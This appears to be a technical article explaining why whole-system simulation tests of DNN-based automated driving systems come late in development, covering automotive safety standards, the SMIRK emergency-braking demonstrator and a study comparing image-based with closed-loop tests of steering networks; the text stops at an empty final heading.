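# Whole-system simulation tests of DNN-controlled vehicles: why they come late and what they show

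## What a whole-system simulation test is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle. It consists of sensors, an on-board computer and its programs, and the links to steering, throttle and brakes. Most of these systems now contain deep neural networks (DNNs), programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A DNN in a car may turn camera images into a list of detected objects, into a planned path, or directly into steering commands. An engineer cannot tell from the network's millions of numerical parameters what the car will do at a given junction, so developers find out by testing.

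A component test checks one part of the vehicle on its own. Developers might feed a pedestrian detector several thousand images and count the pedestrians it misses. A whole-system test runs the complete driving system and judges it by what the vehicle does, such as whether it hit anything or left its lane. Developers usually run component tests first, then whole-system tests in simulation, then tests with a real car. About 90% of automated-driving tests are run in simulation, according to *Survey on Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). A simulated pedestrian can step in front of the car thousands of times at little cost and without putting anyone at risk.

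### From sensors to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of components. Sensors (cameras, radar, and often lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data. A localization program works out where the car is on a map. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

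In a modular system each link is a separate program, and any of them may contain a DNN. Engineers can debug or replace one link without touching the others, but links developed separately may work poorly together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A plain detection score gives a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

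The other design, which engineers call end-to-end, trains a single network to go from camera to controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour this design, consider Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 of 2024 the turning point. They say one network replaced the whole chain from camera input to actuation, along with thousands of lines of hand-written code. Guan and colleagues note that the term also covers many systems that still compute intermediate results, such as a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, because their developers train all the stages together for the final driving plan.

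Testers can check the parts of a modular system separately at many points, but they can run a component test on a pure camera-to-controls network only at its output. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) illustrates such a test with two values, 0.23 and 0.25, and the error between them, 0.02. The test is quick and needs few resources and no driving, but it doesn't show whether an error of 0.02 matters to how the car drives.

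### One step of the loop

To find that out, the tester has to let the output move the car. A simulator does this in short time steps. The state of the simulated world at step t, written x_t, includes the position, heading and speed of the car and of everyone else on the road, the colour of the traffic lights, the height of the sun and whatever else the simulator tracks. Each step consists of three calculations.

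o_t = g(x_t)

The function g is the sensor model. It maps the state to the sensor data o_t, such as the image that a camera behind the windscreen would record from the car's current position.

u_t = π(o_t)

Here π is the driving system under test, networks included, and u_t is its command: so much steering, so much throttle or brake.

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t)

The function f contains the vehicle model, which computes how a car of this weight with these tyres responds to the command. f also computes how the other road users move, and it returns the next state, x_(t+1). The simulator applies g to that state to produce the next image, which shows the road from the new position, and the cycle repeats. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li and Wang, 2023) describes this exchange in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. A server computes the physics and renders the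 scene, and separate client programs compute throttle, brake and steering and send them back. A run produces a sequence of states, one per time step, which a monitoring program can check against the requirements.

Many driving systems use the last several images, not just the latest, so o_t in the equations should stand for all recent sensor data.

This is a closed-loop test, because each output changes the next input. An open-loop test has no f. Its inputs o_1, o_2, o_3, ... come from a recorded drive, and the tester compares each command u_t with a reference, often what the human driver did, and then discards it. Suppose a network's steering leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of its lane. An open-loop test records a one-degree error for each image. In a closed loop at 15 metres per second, the same error moves the car sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, so after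 four seconds it is a metre off its line. From there the camera image may resemble nothing in the training data. Guan and colleagues describe how, in a network trained to imitate human drivers, a small deviation can lead to unfamiliar situations and then to larger errors, until the car leaves the road or hits something.

The network can also do better in the closed loop than on the recording. If it responds to an off-centre image by steering back, the one-degree error disappears within a second or so and the car is fine. An open-loop score cannot distinguish the two cases. Non-reactive simulation is an intermediate arrangement in which the other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. It therefore omits their reactions, such as a driver behind braking.

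### Scenarios and the operational design domain

Each run simulates a scenario, which is a description of the road, the weather, the other road users and how they move. "A pedestrian crosses a country road at dusk" is a scenario in words, and no simulator can execute it until someone fills in numbers. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) describe a program that maps each word to a range of values and draws from that range, so one scenario in words can yield infinitely many runs. They map dusk, for example, to any time between 16:00 and 22:00. In June, 16:00 is broad daylight, so a pass rate over the whole range would mix easy runs with hard ones.

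The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to operate. It can be narrow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system built purely as a demonstrator for a simulator. SMIRK only brakes, and a human does the rest of the driving, so it is much less than a full ADS. Its ODD is a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian moving in a straight line at constant speed, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Dusk is outside this ODD, so a test at dusk would be a test of an extension that the developers never claimed. A good result in daylight is no evidence of how SMIRK would perform at dusk.

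### Robustness of the car and robustness of the network

In ordinary speech a robust system copes with changing conditions. For a whole driving system the definition has to name a requirement and a range of conditions. Let e be one particular choice of everything that may vary (time of day, the pedestrian's speed, the car's initial speed), and let E be the set of all the choices that the developers want to cover. Each e produces its own run. Let d(x_t) be the distance from the car to the nearest other road user at step t, and m the smallest acceptable distance. The system is robust over E if

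d(x_t) ≥ m for every step t of the run, and for every e in E.

The requirement applies to the entire trajectory. A car that keeps a safe distance for 59 seconds and touches a pedestrian in the sixtieth has failed. Li and Wang likewise define safety as requiring every state in any execution to satisfy the constraint.

Research on neural networks uses the word for something smaller. A network N is robust around an input o if a small change δ to that input barely changes the output:

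|N(o + δ) − N(o)| ≤ τ for every δ no larger than ε,

where ε is the size of change that the tester allows and τ the tolerated shift in output. For a detector the condition is usually that the detected object stays the same. There is one input, one output and no time.

Neither property guarantees the other. A detector that processes ten images per second may miss a pedestrian in one of them, and the car may still brake properly using the other nine. A network's output may also be stable but wrong, or it may be right while the brakes are too weak. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that failures are also harder to find at the level of the car, because the tester has to find a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure rather than a single bad image.

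The hardest part to verify is "for every e in E". Only a mathematical proof could cover all of E, and Li and Wang consider such proofs out of reach for complete driving systems; in their view, formal methods work only on components. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues likewise say that testers treat the system as a black box and simulate it because it is so complex. Simulation tests only a sample of E. SMIRK's developers, for example, varied six things: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. Each had three to six classes, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of classes occurred together at least once, and then repeated the set with random shifts of up to 10% in the numbers. Even all 2,430 would have been a sample, because a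 class such as "car speed 10 to 15 metres per second" covers a range of values.

A single collision is therefore enough to refute the claim of robustness, at least for the simulated car, but even a thousand passing runs would not prove it. How much those runs support the claim depends on how the testers chose them.

### Verification and validation

Engineers don't always use "verification" and "validation" in the same sense. In a textbook on software testing, Pezze and Young define verification as checking that two descriptions agree, for example that a program does what its specification requires. Validation compares the specification, or the running system, with what people actually need. SMIRK's specification requires emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and its developers treat a time to collision under four seconds as the trigger. Checking that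 SMIRK brakes at four seconds is verification, and checking whether four seconds is early enough to save the pedestrian is validation.

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 distinguishes verification from validation differently. As Borg and colleagues summarize the standard, verification means testing against hazardous scenarios that the developers already know, and validation means looking for unknown ones. A simulator can serve both purposes, but validation under either definition requires the simulated world to resemble the real one closely enough. The difference in behaviour between the two, called the reality gap, limits the value of any simulated result.

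### Which parts are real

Testers can shrink the simulated share of the loop by putting real parts into it, and they name the test after the part.

Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the real driving software with simulated sensors, a simulated car and a simulated road. It runs on ordinary computers, so a developer can run many copies at once. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation adds the computer that will be installed in the car and feeds it simulated sensor signals, which exposes timing faults. SMIRK's detector took a median of 22.0 milliseconds per image and never more than 51.6, easily fast enough for the required ten images per second, but that requirement applied only to the simulation. On a slower computer in a car, the same software could fail to meet it.

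Vehicle-in-the-loop simulation runs the whole car on an empty track or on rollers while a computer simulates the other road users. Real brakes and tyres replace the vehicle model inside f, but the pedestrian is still simulated. Each step towards the real car removes some modelling error but makes a run slower and more expensive.

### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose SMIRK's developers want to widen its ODD to include a pedestrian crossing at dusk. They would first test the detection component. SMIRK's detector is a DNN that draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image, and a second network rejects any detection that does not resemble the training data, so that the car will not brake for a traffic cone. The developers would generate dusk images with known pedestrian positions and check the results against the existing limits, including a detection rate of at least 93% within 80 metres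 and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.

In daylight, SMIRK met these limits, the second by a wide margin, with 94.4% and 3.2% on verification images not used in training. Within 80 metres, the rejection step cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. That increase suggests possible trouble after sunset, because all the training images showed daylight. At dusk, the detector might well find a dim figure and the second network might discard it as unfamiliar.

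The whole-system test has the same networks control the brakes. SMIRK braked in all 25 daylight scenarios, at the first image after the four-second threshold, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. The second impact speed looks odd because the car had about a second to brake, and in the 15-metre run the same simulated car slowed by almost 8 metres per second over a shorter distance. The cause may lie in the simulated brakes or radar as much as in the scenario, and no test of the detector could have revealed this result.

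Both collisions also passed the test, because its criterion was that SMIRK start emergency braking. They would fail under the requirement d(x_t) ≥ m. To interpret a pass rate, readers need to know which requirement the testers used.

At dusk, the order of the detector's misses would matter as well as their number. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and taking ten images per second when a pedestrian is standing in its lane 30 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 14 metres to stop. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first five images, the car travels 7.5 metres before braking and stops with about 8 metres to spare. If it misses the first twelve, the car travels 18 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at nearly 6 metres per second. In a component test on a thousand images, twelve misses give a detection rate of 98.8%, whether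 they are spread over twelve crossings or consecutive in one. SMIRK's developers therefore added a component requirement that nearly all runs of five consecutive images contain no more than one miss. This narrows the gap between the component test and the whole-system test. But the number of consecutive misses that the car can have without hitting the pedestrian still depends on its speed, its brakes and where the pedestrian stands, and only a closed-loop test includes these factors.

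## Why the whole-system test comes late: the order set by automotive safety standards

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) places open-loop tests of a DNN immediately after training and closed-loop tests once the network is part of a larger system. Car makers worked in a similar order before they used DNNs, because their safety standards build the case for a vehicle's safety from evidence about its parts.

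The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three relevant documents. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that use AI.

### The V-model of ISO 26262

Engineers draw the development of a car as a V. The left arm shows the specifications, each more detailed than the one above it, and the bottom shows the code. The right arm shows the tests, each of which checks the product against the specification at the same height. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses a general version with five levels. The examples in the last column apply it to a car with emergency braking.

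| Specification (read down) | Test (read up) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Acceptance test | The car protects pedestrians on rural roads |
| System | System integration and test | The assembled car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its lane |
| Subsystem or component | Subsystem or component test | The camera unit reports pedestrians up to 80 metres away |
| Program | Program test | The detection program delivers ten results per second |
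| Module | Unit test | One function converts pixels to metres correctly |

The tests of the whole car come last, although engineers wrote the requirements behind them first.

ISO 26262 has the same structure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists the evidence the standard requires for software: a specification of the safety requirements, verification of each unit, verification of the integrated units, and tests of the software embedded in the car's electronics. Integration then continues up to the complete vehicle. The hazard determines how strict the tests must be. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver can control it. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D or, if the risk is low,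 require only ordinary quality management (QM).

Simulation is one way to carry out the tests on the right arm of the V, not a separate level. Software-in-the-loop runs are suited to testing integrated software, and hardware-in-the-loop runs are suited to testing software on its final computer.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that two of the software checks at the bottom of the V, code review and code coverage, do not work for DNNs. They were writing about the standard's first edition, but the problem is not specific to it. Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. A typical network runs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single picture of an empty road can give nearly full coverage. DNNs also complicate the requirements, on the left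 arm of the V. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and Koopman and Wagner argue that the training data therefore act as the requirements, with no clear way to tell whether the data are complete.

Better module tests would not close this gap. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Eder, Huang and Peleska propose module tests that prove the program logic correct under stated assumptions, followed by whole-system tests in simulation and on the real vehicle. Their example is an autonomous freight train whose controller receives a ready-made signal, 0 or 1, indicating whether an obstacle has been detected. In a car, a DNN would have to produce that signal, and the proof would not cover the DNN. The tests near the top of the V must therefore catch errors that unit tests would catch in ordinary software. Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended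 simulated tests of the whole system for this reason.

The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* dates from 2018. It replaced the 2011 edition, according to the foreword to Part 3. A third edition is in preparation, and a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 starts on 14 October 2026.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A car can injure someone even when none of its parts has failed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path and leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262, this hazard was rated QM (quality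 management), partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the developers still have to assess the remaining risk, because the accident could cause serious injury and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

Abbaspour and colleagues work from the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through its steps:

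1. Developers specify the system, identify its hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. They look for weaknesses and for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun shining into the camera.
3. If a weakness calls for a change, they change the design and start again from the specification.
4. Once no further change seems necessary, they choose test methods and set numerical targets.
5. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, first of all to verify the design.
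6. They show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable.
7. They write the argument for release, and after release they monitor the cars on the road.

Developers test known scenarios on components, such as the sensors or the planning algorithm, and on the integrated system. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) notes that a whole-vehicle scenario test is judged by the vehicle's behaviour. Simulation suits known scenarios well because they have already been described. Abbaspour and colleagues add that developers can set their numerical targets for simulation, a test track or the road.

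Betschinske and colleagues report that the recommended methods for finding unknown scenarios include exploring real traffic and running long-term fleet tests. Simulation can help with some of this search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates scenarios and flags one as unknown and unsafe if the simulated vehicle breaks a safety limit at any moment of the run. Such a generator can find combinations that nobody had thought of, such as a parked van, a running child and a wet road. It cannot produce an object or a behaviour that nobody has modelled, so real driving is still necessary. Once testers have found a hazardous scenario, it counts as known, and they can run it on every later version of the car.

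### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, covers vehicle-level risks that arise from AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It addresses machine learning in general and does not cover DNNs in detail. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, but the first edition, from December 2024, remains current.

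The specification extends the V-model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists steps for AI components that include checking the training and test data and monitoring the AI's behaviour in operation. ISO 26262 still applies to ordinary software, even inside an AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a pre-processing step that contains no AI.

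Developers first verify the AI system by itself and then validate it inside the car. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the AI system must still meet its safety requirements once it is part of the surrounding system. In the ISO specification's table of contents, the headings of the testing chapter follow a similar order: component tests, integration, a comparison of virtual with physical tests, and safety validation. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the specification recommends scenario tests and simulation.

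An "AI system" in this sense may be only a small part of the car. In SMIRK, the emergency-braking demonstrator from the previous section, it would be the pedestrian detector and the network that rejects unfamiliar detections, so testing it on images would still be a component test.

### Five reasons for waiting

The standards set where whole-system tests come in the V-model, but developers can still start them earlier or later. Some reasons for starting late are better than others.

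The first prototype and the final combination of software cannot be tested until they exist, but teams have much less reason to wait in between. They can test a new detector by installing it in last month's driving software, or test a new planner by having the simulator supply a perfect list of objects while other engineers finish the perception software. Teams with an end-to-end network hardly have to wait at all, because the network produces steering commands as soon as training ends. Ul Haq and colleagues connected publicly available networks of this kind to a commercial simulator without building a car around them.

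**Avoiding a collision depends on the whole car, including its speed and brakes.** A test of the detector alone therefore needs a substitute target, such as SMIRK's limit of one miss in five consecutive images. Someone has to derive that target from the requirement on the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, but that it has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. A car could then pass every component test without anyone knowing how likely it is to collide. Whole-system tests are therefore necessary, but this is no reason to run them late, since early closed-loop runs would help engineers find out how many misses the car can tolerate.

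**Closed-loop tests take longer to run.** Suppose one computer runs everything in sequence. A component test that runs a network on 100,000 stored images, at 10 milliseconds each, takes about 17 minutes. A whole-system test of 1,000 scenarios, at 25 minutes each, takes about 17 days.

100,000 × 0.01 s = 1,000 s ≈ 17 minutes

1,000 × 25 min = 25,000 min ≈ 417 hours

The whole-system test takes 1,500 times as long. Twenty-five minutes per scenario is plausible for a detailed simulator, since Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours for just over 700 scenarios. The network accounts for very little of the time. If each scenario contains one minute of driving at ten images per second, the network processes 600,000 images in the whole test, which takes 100 minutes. The other 415 hours are spent rendering the images, computing the physics and running everything else.

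Scenarios do not depend on one another, so a developer with 100 computers can run them in parallel and have the results in a little over four hours. Computing time alone therefore doesn't force anyone to wait until the end of a project, though it does make a faster first filter attractive. Driving 20 candidate networks through all the scenarios would take about 8,300 computer-hours, against 2,100 if image tests had already eliminated 15. The filter is only useful if the networks with good image scores also drive well, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the two kinds of test often give conflicting results.

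A collision alone doesn't show which part of the system caused it. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, the planner may have expected her to stop, or the brakes may have been too weak. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), which deals mainly with drones, notes that the same recorded data can have different causes depending on the controller's mode and the surroundings. Without that context, engineers struggle to work out which change made a system worse. If every part has already passed its own tests, they have fewer likely causes to check, although a detector with a good score still misses some pedestrians.

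In simulation, the engineers can also repeat the collision with perfect object data in place of the detector's output. If the car still hits the pedestrian, something other than the detector is at fault. Randomness can spoil such comparisons. Koopman and Wagner give the example of a planner that generates random candidate paths. A tester may be able to reproduce its behaviour in a unit test by controlling the random numbers, but this can be practically impossible in a real vehicle. These are good reasons to test the parts first, though the closed-loop run could still follow on the same day.

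**A test result applies only to the version tested.** If developers simulate version 41 and sell version 42, they have to argue that nothing relevant changed in between, and they cannot establish that for a retrained network by reading its code. The simulation run that decides the release must therefore use the exact software and network parameters that will go into the cars. This release candidate exists only near the end of development. This is the strongest of the five reasons, but it applies only to the deciding run and is no reason to postpone other runs.

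### Why simulation precedes the track and the road

Stocco describes real-world tests as costly, risky and constrained. A failed test on a track may destroy a dummy and damage a prototype, and on a public road it may kill someone. Track time is also scarce. If a team can repeat only 30 of its 1,000 scenarios with a real car, it needs the simulated results to choose which 30. Eder and colleagues expect that most tests of complex autonomous vehicles will have to run in simulation because the real vehicle cannot run them all. They add that developers must then justify treating the simulator as a trustworthy replica.

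The arithmetic of road tests is another reason to simulate first. Betschinske and colleagues take a formula from ISO 21448 for the distance a test fleet must drive without a single hazardous event:

τ = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the acceptable number of events per kilometre, and α is the largest acceptable probability of passing a car whose event rate exceeds A. If A is one event per million kilometres, which Abbaspour and colleagues use as an example of a target, and α is 5%, the fleet has to drive 3.0 million kilometres. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the route is representative of the conditions the car will meet.

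If an event occurs after 2.9 million kilometres, the car fails the test. Depending on how serious the event is, the developers may have to modify the system and begin a new test. They cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because this would increase the chance of accepting a bad car. Before the fleet sets out, they therefore want to find any fault that an afternoon of simulation can reveal.

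Betschinske and colleagues also assessed ten ways of reducing the distance and found none that could fully replace real driving. One was to do the driving in a simulator. They could calculate its benefit precisely, but they rated it not ready for use, a rating they call subjective.

### Late discovery and earlier runs

The obvious objection to testing late is that faults found late take more work to fix. Suppose the release candidate hits pedestrians at dusk. The developers may have to collect and label thousands of dusk images, retrain the detector, and repeat its component tests and then the 417 hours of simulation. If the camera itself is too weak in poor light, they may need a different camera in a car that is almost ready for production. If they had found the problem a year earlier, they might have only had to change the parts order and the data collection plan.

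Developers can run closed-loop tests on each build (each complete version of the software) instead of waiting. Fifty scenarios at 25 minutes each take about two hours on ten computers, so they can easily run overnight. The full set can run every week or before larger changes. Late discovery is then a risk mainly for failures that the smaller set doesn't trigger.

Recent publications support part of this reply. Agrawal and colleagues call simulation standard practice across several fields. They propose a cycle in which each failure leads to new scenarios and regression tests, which developers repeat to check that an old fault has not returned. But their proposal, AutonomyLens, is an early design aimed chiefly at drones. They also describe present workflows as often ad hoc, with set-up bottlenecks of a week, which would rule out a fresh set-up for every nightly build. In a 2026 lecture, Stocco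 presents simulation as one stage after training but does not specify how often developers repeat it. Neither source documents a car maker that runs closed-loop tests on every build. The method is available, but it is much less clear how widely car makers use it.

Simulated drives early in development also have a different purpose from those run before release, even in the same simulator. During development, engineers look for failures and change the car, the scenarios and sometimes the pass criteria as they learn. To produce evidence for release, they should fix the software and the criteria in advance and include scenarios that nobody used for tuning. If they have spent a year repairing the car against the same 1,000 scenarios, a 100% pass rate mostly shows that the repairs worked on those scenarios.

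Repeated attempts at the release test weaken the evidence too. Suppose a car is slightly worse than acceptable and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers run five independent tests and their changes between tests make no difference, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Readers of a release result therefore need to know how many earlier attempts failed. The United Nations rules of 2026 add legal conditions for using simulation as release evidence.

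### What retraining does to earlier results

When engineers correct one function in ordinary software, they can often trace which parts of the program use it and repeat only the affected tests. But retraining a DNN usually changes parameters throughout the network, so any of its outputs may change.

A new detector can miss pedestrians that the old one found, even if its average score is unchanged. Suppose each detector misses 5,000 of the same 100,000 pedestrians, and 3,000 of these are missed by both. Both detectors score 95%, but the new one misses 2,000 pedestrians that the old one found. If enough of these misses come in a row, the car may hit a pedestrian in a scenario that it passed with the old detector.

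After retraining a network, developers need new component results for the network and new whole-system results for the car. Earlier tests of the brakes remain valid, as do tests of an unchanged planner on fixed lists of objects. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to operation. A modification can be smaller than retraining. In one of their examples, the car alerts the driver and slows down when its confidence that it is inside its operational design domain falls below 0.80. Developers may raise that threshold to 0.85 to reduce risk. The network's scores stay the same, but the car will slow down more often, perhaps with other traffic close behind.

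Each time a network is retrained, a developer with 100 computers can rerun 1,000 simulated scenarios in about four hours, but nobody can repeat three million kilometres of driving. Much of the whole-system evidence for the newest version will therefore come from simulation, while much of the road evidence will be about earlier versions.

Retraining the network may also invalidate part of the evidence for the simulator. Suppose the developers showed that version 41 behaves similarly on simulated and real images. After retraining, version 42 may rely on different details of an image, including one that the simulator renders badly. The developers would therefore have to repeat at least some of the comparison with the real car before they could trust a pass in simulation.

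## Driving networks tested on recorded images and then in control of a simulated car

Ul Haq and colleagues compared image tests with closed-loop tests by running the same networks through the same scenarios, once on stored images and once in control of a simulated car. The networks come from a 2016 public competition and can only steer, so the results describe older systems, not current cars. But the study's simple design makes the later comparisons easier to follow.

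### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda each compute a steering angle from the images of one forward-facing camera. Autumn uses the apparent motion between images. Chauffeur and Komanda use a sequence of earlier images, the last 100 in Chauffeur's case. The developers trained all three networks on 33,808 images from a video of a human driver. On 5,614 images from a second video, the mean steering errors were about 0.9° for Autumn, 1.4° for Chauffeur and 1.0° for Komanda.

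The scenarios ran in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Each specified values for 32 attributes of the road, the car, the weather and the surroundings, and 90 scenarios were enough for every pair of attribute values to occur together at least once.

For the component test, PreScan drove the car along the road without the network and stored the camera images, each with the steering angle that the road called for. The network then predicted an angle for every image. Its score was the mean absolute error (MAE):

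MAE = (|θ_1 − p_1| + |θ_2 − p_2| + ... + |θ_n − p_n|) / n

Here θ_i is the stored angle for image i and p_i is the network's prediction. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and its score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane during the run.

Ul Haq and colleagues counted a closed-loop run as a pass if that distance stayed below about one metre. To set a matching limit for the image test, they calculated the steering error that would take a car one metre off its line at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. This was about 2.5°, so a mean error below that was a pass.

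| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed on images, failed in closed loop | Failed on images, passed in closed loop | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

The two tests disagreed 152 times, and in 150 of those cases the network passed the image test but failed the simulated drive. The two exceptions were close to the limits and happened on short roads. On a longer road, the car would have drifted further.

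Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed on images also failed in the closed loop, so a failure on images was a strong warning. A pass on images made closed-loop failure only slightly less likely. Of the 194 scenarios that passed on images, 150 (77%) failed in the closed loop, compared with 83% of all scenarios.

Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which a developer could safely skip the closed-loop run. They ran several hundred more scenarios and used a program to extract if-then rules from the scenarios' attributes. The best rule for predicting agreement between the two tests applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, and it was right 71% of the time, plus or minus ten points. A rule for predicting disagreement was much more accurate, since Autumn's two results differed in 95% of scenarios on curved roads. The rules did not hold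 across networks. Chauffeur steers badly on curves in both tests, so a curved road was weak evidence that its results would agree.

They consider image tests sufficient for one kind of system, a network that warns the driver but never steers, because its errors don't change the next image.

### How a small steering error becomes a lane departure

In one scenario, a network's error was below 1° on every stored image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues explain this by the accumulation of small errors. If a car travels at speed v, points away from its lane by an angle θ and nothing corrects it, its sideways distance after t seconds is

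y = v · t · sin θ.

At 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), an angle of 2.5° puts the car about a metre off its line in 2.7 seconds, and 1° does so in about seven seconds. A network with a constant error of 1° would pass the image test comfortably but leave its lane in any scenario that lasts long enough.

This calculation treats a steering error as a heading error, and the two are different. Heading is the direction in which the car points, and steering changes it. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off, the car keeps turning, and its sideways distance grows roughly with the square of the time:

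y ≈ v² · δ · t² / (2L)

where δ is the wheel error in radians and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.7 metres, the car is a metre off after 1.3 seconds. If the 2.5° applies to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels, it takes about five seconds. Ul Haq and colleagues could not find a statement of the unit in the competition's data and followed an earlier paper's reading. The limit of 2.5° is therefore a convention more than a physical boundary. They report that halving it changes the counts but not the conclusion that the image test is too optimistic.

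Both formulas also leave out the network's own corrections. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad things can get without them. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations that the human driver reaches, the network makes a mistake with probability ε per step. In the worst case, a single mistake spoils every remaining step. Adding up the possible mistakes gives an expected extra cost of at most

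ε · (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2,

so the cost can grow with the square of the length of the drive. At ten steps per second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, a ten-second drive loses at most half a step on average, and a one-minute drive loses up to 18. The drive is six times as long and the loss is 36 times as large.

The quadratic figure is an upper bound on the loss. It assumes that the network never recovers from a mistake, and ε covers only the situations a human driver gets into. If the network always recovers within 20 steps, the loss is at most 20εT, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive and comes to 0.2 steps in ten seconds and 1.2 in a minute. The loss therefore depends on how the network behaves just after a mistake, and a recording of good human driving contains few such moments.

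### Failures that the simulator may have caused

Between 72 and 76 of the 90 closed-loop runs failed, depending on the network. Predicting failure for every scenario would therefore have matched the closed-loop results at least 80% of the time, far more often than the image test did. The networks had learned from camera images of real roads, but the scenarios used computer graphics. Some scenarios included snow, rain or fog, while the competition's test video contains only sunshine. The simulated car also may not respond to steering as the real one did.

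Ul Haq and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They matched 92 simulated scenarios with stretches of the real test video in which the steering was similar, and compared each network's errors on the two. The mean errors differed on average by 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute. That is reasonable for the image test, at least for Autumn and Komanda, but Chauffeur's average difference was most of the 2.5° that the limit allows. The conclusion is harder to accept for the closed loop because, as they argue themselves, errors accumulate there, and an extra 1° can put the car a metre off its line within seven seconds.

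Both tests used PreScan images, so poor graphics cannot fully explain why their results disagreed. The images in the first test all came from a well-driven car. The closed-loop test added views from the edge of the lane, and nobody checked how the networks handled such views on a real road. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network with a low image error can still drive unsafely in PreScan, but it provides little evidence about how often a real car with these networks would leave its lane.

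### The replication of 2023

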